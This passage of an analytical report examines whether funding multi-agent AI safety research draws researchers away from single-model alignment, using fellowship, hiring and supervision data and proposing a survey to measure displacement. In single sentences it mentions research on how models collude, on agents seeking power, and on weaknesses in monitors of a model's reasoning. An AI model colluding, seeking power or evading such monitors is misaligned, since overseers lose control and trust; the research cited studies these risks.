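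The evidence applies least to employees of AI labs. Biomedical professors choose a topic and look for money to pursue it, and Myers measured how grants affect that choice. At Anthropic or Google DeepMind, a manager can move an alignment researcher to a multi-agent team without a grant, and the researcher's pay may not change. Such a move depends on the company's incentives and on who else it can hire.

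A funder could measure displacement directly by copying Myers's comparison of winners and losers. It would record which applicants narrowly missed an award and check what they were working on two years later. If 3 out of 20 were doing single-model alignment, the best estimate of $d$ would be 0.15. With only 20 people, though, the true share could plausibly be between about 3% and 38%. At the assumed level of supervision, alignment would then lose between 17 and 34 researcher-years to a $10 million call. Several funders would have to pool their lists to narrow that range.

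## Where AI safety researchers come from and what limits their number

Two recent studies of hiring in AI safety suggest that employers can usually replace junior researchers who leave but struggle to find senior people who can train junior ones.

For one of these studies, John Teichman of MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders from laboratories, nonprofits, companies, think tanks and government bodies in the last quarter of 2025. MATS, the training programme that helped pay for the corrigibility work, calls the result a synthesis of impressions, not a quantitative study.

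The other study, *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (2026), reviews about three years of writing on the subject, up to late April 2026. Its author had been in the field for only four months and warns that most of the information comes from a few organisations, especially MATS. The two studies agree about technical research, but this is partly because the review relies on Teichman's interviews.

### Many applicants, few supervisors

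Teichman's interviewees said that a senior researcher can supervise only so many juniors before the quality of the work suffers, even if there is money to hire more. Organisations therefore look for people who need little supervision, relying mostly on having worked with the candidate before or on a reference from someone they trust. Some of the larger organisations clearly had room to grow, but internal limits on headcount stopped them from hiring.

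There are many junior AI safety researchers. The review forecasts that AI safety research fellowships will produce 2,000–2,500 graduates in 2026, although many of the fellowships accept fewer than 3% of applicants. According to the tally on the Effective Altruism Forum, technical AI safety was growing by only about 125 FTEs a year. At that rate, there would be 16–20 graduating fellows for each new job. The comparison is rough because some people do more than one fellowship and the tally left out many academics.

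MATS reports that 80% of its alumni from before 2025 went on to work in AI safety. If fellows from every programme did so at the same rate, this year's graduates would add at least 1,600 people to the field, about 13 times the growth in the tally. Either the field is growing much faster than the tally shows, or most fellows from other programmes don't get jobs in AI safety. The review's author suspects that shorter and remote programmes have a lower rate than MATS.

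A 3% acceptance rate also makes the competition look worse than it is, because people apply to several programmes. Someone who applied to ten, with an independent 3% chance at each, would have about a 26% chance of getting into at least one.

If a multi-agent team hires a junior researcher away from an alignment group, the group might lose a few months of work, since it can advertise the post and the same supervisor can train a replacement. If the team hires the supervisor instead, the juniors lose their training as well. With five juniors who would each get half as much done alone, alignment loses $1 + 5 \times 0.5 = 3.5$ researcher-years for every year the supervisor is away, which is close to the value of 3 used earlier for a supervisor's year. If the juniors could do nothing useful alone, the loss would be 6.

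Some supervisors train far more than five people. Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher, has supervised about 60 MATS fellows. Recruiting someone like him into multi-agent research could harm single-model alignment more than recruiting several of his former students.

Part-time supervision is apparently easier to find. MATS's Winter 2024 cohort had 20 mentors for 63 fellows, and its Summer 2026 cohort had 100 mentors for 120 fellows. MATS asks mentors to meet their fellows for at least an hour a week, which is 2.5% of a 40-hour week and a quarter of the half-day assumed earlier, though some mentors give two or three hours. Supervising someone for an hour a week over one summer is also a much smaller commitment than employing them.

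Funders can reduce the burden further by paying research managers, who help fellows plan their work and get past obstacles. According to the review, a good research manager doesn't have to be a great researcher. At MATS, research managers meet most fellows and mentors every week.

Supervisors may become more valuable as AI improves. Teichman's interviewees expected to need fewer juniors to run experiments within two to five years, because AI agents would do more of that work and experienced engineers get better results from the agents. Most of the technical organisations expected to place more value within two years on people who can start new lines of research. Multi-agent safety is a young field that also needs such people, so it may compete with alignment for the researchers alignment would find hardest to replace. These are forecasts. When a reader asked how well a similar MATS study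 from 2024 had held up, MATS replied that it hadn't formally checked but thought the earlier categories of researcher were still sound.

Grantmakers and people with security skills are also scarce. Nearly half of the AI laboratory posts on the job board of 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, required information security skills, according to an analysis that the review cites, and few programmes train people for AI security. Multi-agent security probably draws on the same people. One grantmaker estimates that only 30–60 grantmakers worldwide work on AI safety. If two of them spent a year choosing multi-agent projects, that would use 3–7% of that year's supply of grantmakers, regardless of what the funded researchers had worked on before.

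### The best juniors may be scarce too

The review reports that many fellowships accept fewer people than they have room for, which is some evidence against the idea that good juniors are plentiful. A programme that has a thousand applicants and still leaves places empty has evidently decided that the remaining applicants aren't good enough. An alignment team hiring from the same pool to fill a gap might decide the same.

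If so, a multi-agent programme with high standards would hurt alignment more than you would expect from the number of applicants. Every employer wants juniors who need little supervision, and a multi-agent fellowship would choose them too. Teichman's interviewees also complained that a three-month project is often too short to show who can work independently and who does well only under close supervision. An alignment group that lost an independent researcher might need several attempts to replace them.

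Programmes may also have empty places because they turn away people who are just as good as those they accept. Some fellowships receive thousands of applications, so reviewers have little time for each, and according to the review, even the best ways of assessing candidates correlate only moderately with how they do in the job.

More accurate selection would help both fields find good people, but it would also make each person that one field takes from the other a bigger loss. Suppose ability follows a bell curve, a programme takes the top 1% of applicants by its own scores, and alignment teams fill vacancies from the next 1%. If the scores measured ability perfectly, the replacements would be about half a standard deviation weaker on average. If the correlation between scores and ability were only 0.5, they would be about a quarter of a standard deviation weaker. Even this smaller gap could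 matter a lot if a few exceptional researchers produce most of the important results.

### Who has entered multi-agent safety

The Cooperative AI Foundation publishes a short biography of each of its PhD fellows, which gives some idea of where multi-agent researchers come from. *Announcing the 2025 Cooperative AI PhD Fellows* (2025) introduced 16 people chosen from 177 applications, and *Announcing the 2026 Cooperative AI PhD Fellows* (2026) introduced 14 chosen from 240. The acceptance rate fell from 9% to 6%.

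Nine of the 30 biographies mention research on making single models behave well. Rachel Freedman, for example, works on reward modelling and interpretability at Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI, and Aashiq Muhamed uses interpretability to find out how models collude. The count depends on a few borderline cases, such as Zora Che, who is included for work on making models robust to attack, and Chandler Smith, who is left out despite having a grant that covers AI control as well as multi-agent security.

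The other 21 came mainly from game theory, multi-agent learning, human-computer interaction, and cognitive science. Some already knew the AI safety field. Five of the 30 fellows mention MATS, and three of those five, including Smith and Akash Agrawal of the corrigibility paper, don't describe any earlier work purely about single models.

About 30% of the fellows (nine of 30) had some background in single-model alignment, but the share drawn away from that field could be lower or higher. Some of the nine were probably going to study interactions between agents anyway. Jennifer Za Nzambi, one of the clearest examples of a move between the fields, previously looked for weaknesses in methods that monitor a model's written reasoning and now studies how teams of agents coordinate. But she was already making that move at MATS before the foundation chose her. Some of the other 21 might have joined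 an alignment group instead, as could an auction theorist tempted by the Alignment Project.

The terms of the fellowship also make it unlikely to change what many people work on. The Cooperative AI Foundation accepts students who already have funding. Most fellows get money for conferences, computing and similar costs, and only the highest-ranked receive living expenses, of up to $40,000 a year for three years. A student who already has a supervisor and a salary would probably have done much the same research without the fellowship. In that case the fellowship takes very little research away from alignment and adds little to multi-agent safety.

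Hardly any of the fellows are economists, although the fellowship is open to any department. Julia Karbing has a background in economics and philosophy and Nzambi in computer science and economics, but none of the 30 mentions an economics doctorate. Game theory is much better represented, through computer scientists such as Emanuel Tewolde and Ratip Emin Berker, both students of Vincent Conitzer. If economists give up the least alignment work by studying AI collusion, this fellowship isn't yet reaching them.

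Most of the supervisors named in the biographies also come from outside alignment. Two of the 2025 fellows are students of Stuart Russell, a prominent alignment researcher at Berkeley, but a fellowship for a student he already supervises takes little extra time from him.

Money was the immediate limit on the size of the Cooperative AI Research Fellowship in Cape Town. The fellowship had over 1,000 applicants, according to Manifund's fundraising page *Fund a Fellow for the Cooperative AI Research Fellowship* (2025). The organisers could take up to 15 fellows but at first had money for only six, at about $20,500 each. Ten people took part in the end, according to the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Africa's First Cooperative AI Fellowship Draws to a Successful Close* (2026).

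The fellowship named eight mentors. Six worked at universities or research institutes, among them Conitzer and Max Kleiman-Weiner, and the others were Lewis Hammond of the foundation and Joel Leibo of Google DeepMind. Some of them may also supervise single-model work, but most already studied cooperation, so their mentoring took little time away from alignment. Only 9% of the budget, or about $1,850 per fellow, went to research managers.

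Two of the doctoral fellows from 2025 helped run the programme, Claude Formanek as a research manager and Berker as an assistant mentor. This suggests that multi-agent safety can find some of its supervisors among its own doctoral students. Both were well into their own research by then, though, so it doesn't show that a fellowship can turn a beginner into a supervisor in a year.

The foundation's summer school reaches more people for less time. Over 65 students and early-career professionals attended in 2025 (Cooperative AI Foundation, *Cooperative AI Summer School 2025*, 2025), and 45 attended in 2026. The organisers try to select a mix of computer scientists, social scientists and people who study complex systems. Tilli (2025) reported in *Introducing CAIF's Impact Report* that 74% of those who attended in 2024 said the school had made them more motivated to pursue a career in cooperative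 AI. That figure doesn't distinguish participants who would otherwise have gone into interpretability from those who would have gone into banking.

Some people also take part in more than one programme, so adding up the places in each would overstate the number of entrants. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *‘Cooperative AI Summer School 2026’ Event Recap* (2026) lists Matīss Apinis, Nathaniel Sauerberg and Agrawal among the four members of the winning project team, and Formanek won the prize for best poster. Apinis, Sauerberg and Agrawal were already doctoral fellows.

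### Multi-agent work inside alignment programmes

Programmes that mainly train alignment researchers have limited room for multi-agent safety. MATS's Autumn 2026 programme has seven tracks, none specifically about multi-agent safety. MATS added two tracks that season, one on biosecurity and one for people who want to found organisations or build the field.

Some mentors in these tracks take on multi-agent topics. Samuel Albanie has supervised Nzambi's work on coordination. Ngo says in the profile *Richard Ngo* that most of his group's work aims at a multi-agent understanding of intelligence. One of the group's projects treated a person's past, present and future selves as players in a game. Much of the group's work is about how a single mind works, so it would count as multi-agent safety only under a loose definition.

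A multi-agent fellow takes a place from alignment only if the total number of places is fixed. The total at MATS isn't fixed, since the programme has grown and has moved to three cohorts a year to expand (MATS, 2026). Outside money can also add a mentor and fellows together. *A Look At Our Recent Partnerships To Support Early-Career Researchers* (2025) reports that the Cooperative AI Foundation paid $34,147 for two MATS scholars, Che and Jinyeop Song, to work with Kleiman-Weiner. If MATS had no spare offices or managers, those two might have taken places from alignment researchers, but a programme adding places every year could probably fit them in.

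That grant also shows that money can go in the other direction. Song developed a way to measure how much power a language-model agent has, because of the risk that agents will seek power. Power-seeking is a standard concern of single-model alignment, but a foundation for multi-agent safety funded the work. Researchers move in that direction too. Caspar Oesterheld, who worked out several of the results on programs that cooperate, spoke at the 2026 summer school as a member of Redwood Research, which is best known for its work on control. His talk was still about how agents can settle on good outcomes, so he hasn't clearly left multi-agent safety, but he now works with alignment researchers.

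### The pull of the laboratories

Laboratories want multi-agent specialists mainly for commercial reasons rather than for safety. *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together*, published by the research organisation Epoch AI in August 2025, noted that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had all advertised for people with multi-agent expertise during the previous year. Epoch AI explained that several copies of a model can try different approaches to a hard problem or finish separate parts of a job at the same time. In Anthropic's tests, a group of Claude agents did 90.2% better at research tasks than a single agent, though it used about 15 times as many tokens as an ordinary chat.

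At that time, developers mostly got agents to cooperate by writing detailed instructions that gave each one a role. Epoch AI predicted that laboratories would instead train models to divide up work and coordinate by themselves. OpenAI was evidently doing some of this training before the attack on Hugging Face.

An expert in multi-agent reinforcement learning would be a natural hire to train agents to cooperate, but might have no responsibility for what the agents cooperate on. Auction theorists are less likely to get such job offers.

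The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Fellows' Spotlight* (2026) reports that Niklas Lauffer, one of the 2025 doctoral fellows, recently finished his doctorate at Berkeley and is joining Google DeepMind as a research scientist. He studied AI safety through multi-agent learning, and could use that training for either safety or capability work at a laboratory. Most of the other fellows had not yet had time to finish their doctorates, so we can infer little from his case about how many will take similar jobs.

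Safety programmes also lead to jobs at AI laboratories, often on their safety teams. MATS says that fellows in the group run by Anthropic's mentors often go on to safety research at Anthropic, Redwood Research or OpenAI. In a 2024 survey, MATS found three alumni working on AI capabilities, including two at Anthropic who worked at least partly on pretraining, the first stage of building a model.

There seems to be no published count of academics in multi-agent learning or economics who joined laboratories in 2025 and 2026, or of how many of them work on safety. But a hypothetical comparison shows that a few moves could take more researchers from alignment than a grant programme would. With a displacement share of 30%, the 50 researcher-years assumed earlier for the joint call would take 15 from alignment, equivalent to seven or eight people for two years. If the three laboratories each persuaded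 three alignment researchers to build teams of agents for customers, alignment would lose nine people, probably for longer.

Universities compete for these people too. MIT has a postdoctoral programme in multi-agent AI that covers machine learning, reinforcement learning and game theory. Someone who takes a post there might never work on multi-agent safety or single-model alignment. Many researchers who leave multi-agent safety when a grant ends may also go to capability work or ordinary academic research rather than back to alignment.

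### How to measure the displacement share

No published study seems to have measured how many people in multi-agent safety would otherwise have worked on single-model alignment. A MATS survey used a method fairly close to what such a study would need. *Where do MATS alumni go?*, an analysis of the programme's data, reports that in the third quarter of 2025, 123 alumni described where they were working and how MATS had affected them. But answering was voluntary, and successful alumni were more likely to do it. Respondents could also only guess what they would have done without MATS.

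A survey of multi-agent safety could reduce the guesswork by asking what people had done, such as which other jobs and grants they had applied for. It would also have to include supervisors and previous employers, because applicants can't know what those people lost.

| Whom to ask | What to ask | What the answer would show |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants, before they hear the result | Which other posts and grants have you applied for, and which have you been offered? | What the winners would probably have done without the grant |
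| Applicants who narrowly missed a grant, a year later | What are you working on now? | Whether the applicants' stated alternatives were realistic |
| Supervisors of the winners | How many hours a week does this take, and what did you stop doing? | How much supervision alignment loses |
| Alignment groups that lost someone | Did you fill the post, how long did it take, and how good is the replacement? | How much of the loss is permanent |

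Applicants have a reason to say whatever they think the funder wants to hear. For example, a funder of multi-agent research might want to hear that its money changed someone's career. An independent organisation should therefore collect the answers and give the funder only totals, after the funder has made its decisions.

About 60 answers would be enough to estimate a displacement share of 20% to within roughly ten percentage points. The 30 doctoral fellows, the 10 Cape Town fellows and the 10–33 projects that the joint call could support add up to 50–73 awards, though a few people may hold more than one. So the funders could get a usable estimate only if nearly all of them took part. They would have to start with the next round, because it is too late to ask past winners what they were planning before they won. Applications for the Cooperative AI Foundation's *2027 Cooperative AI PhD Fellowship*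 close on 20 December 2026.
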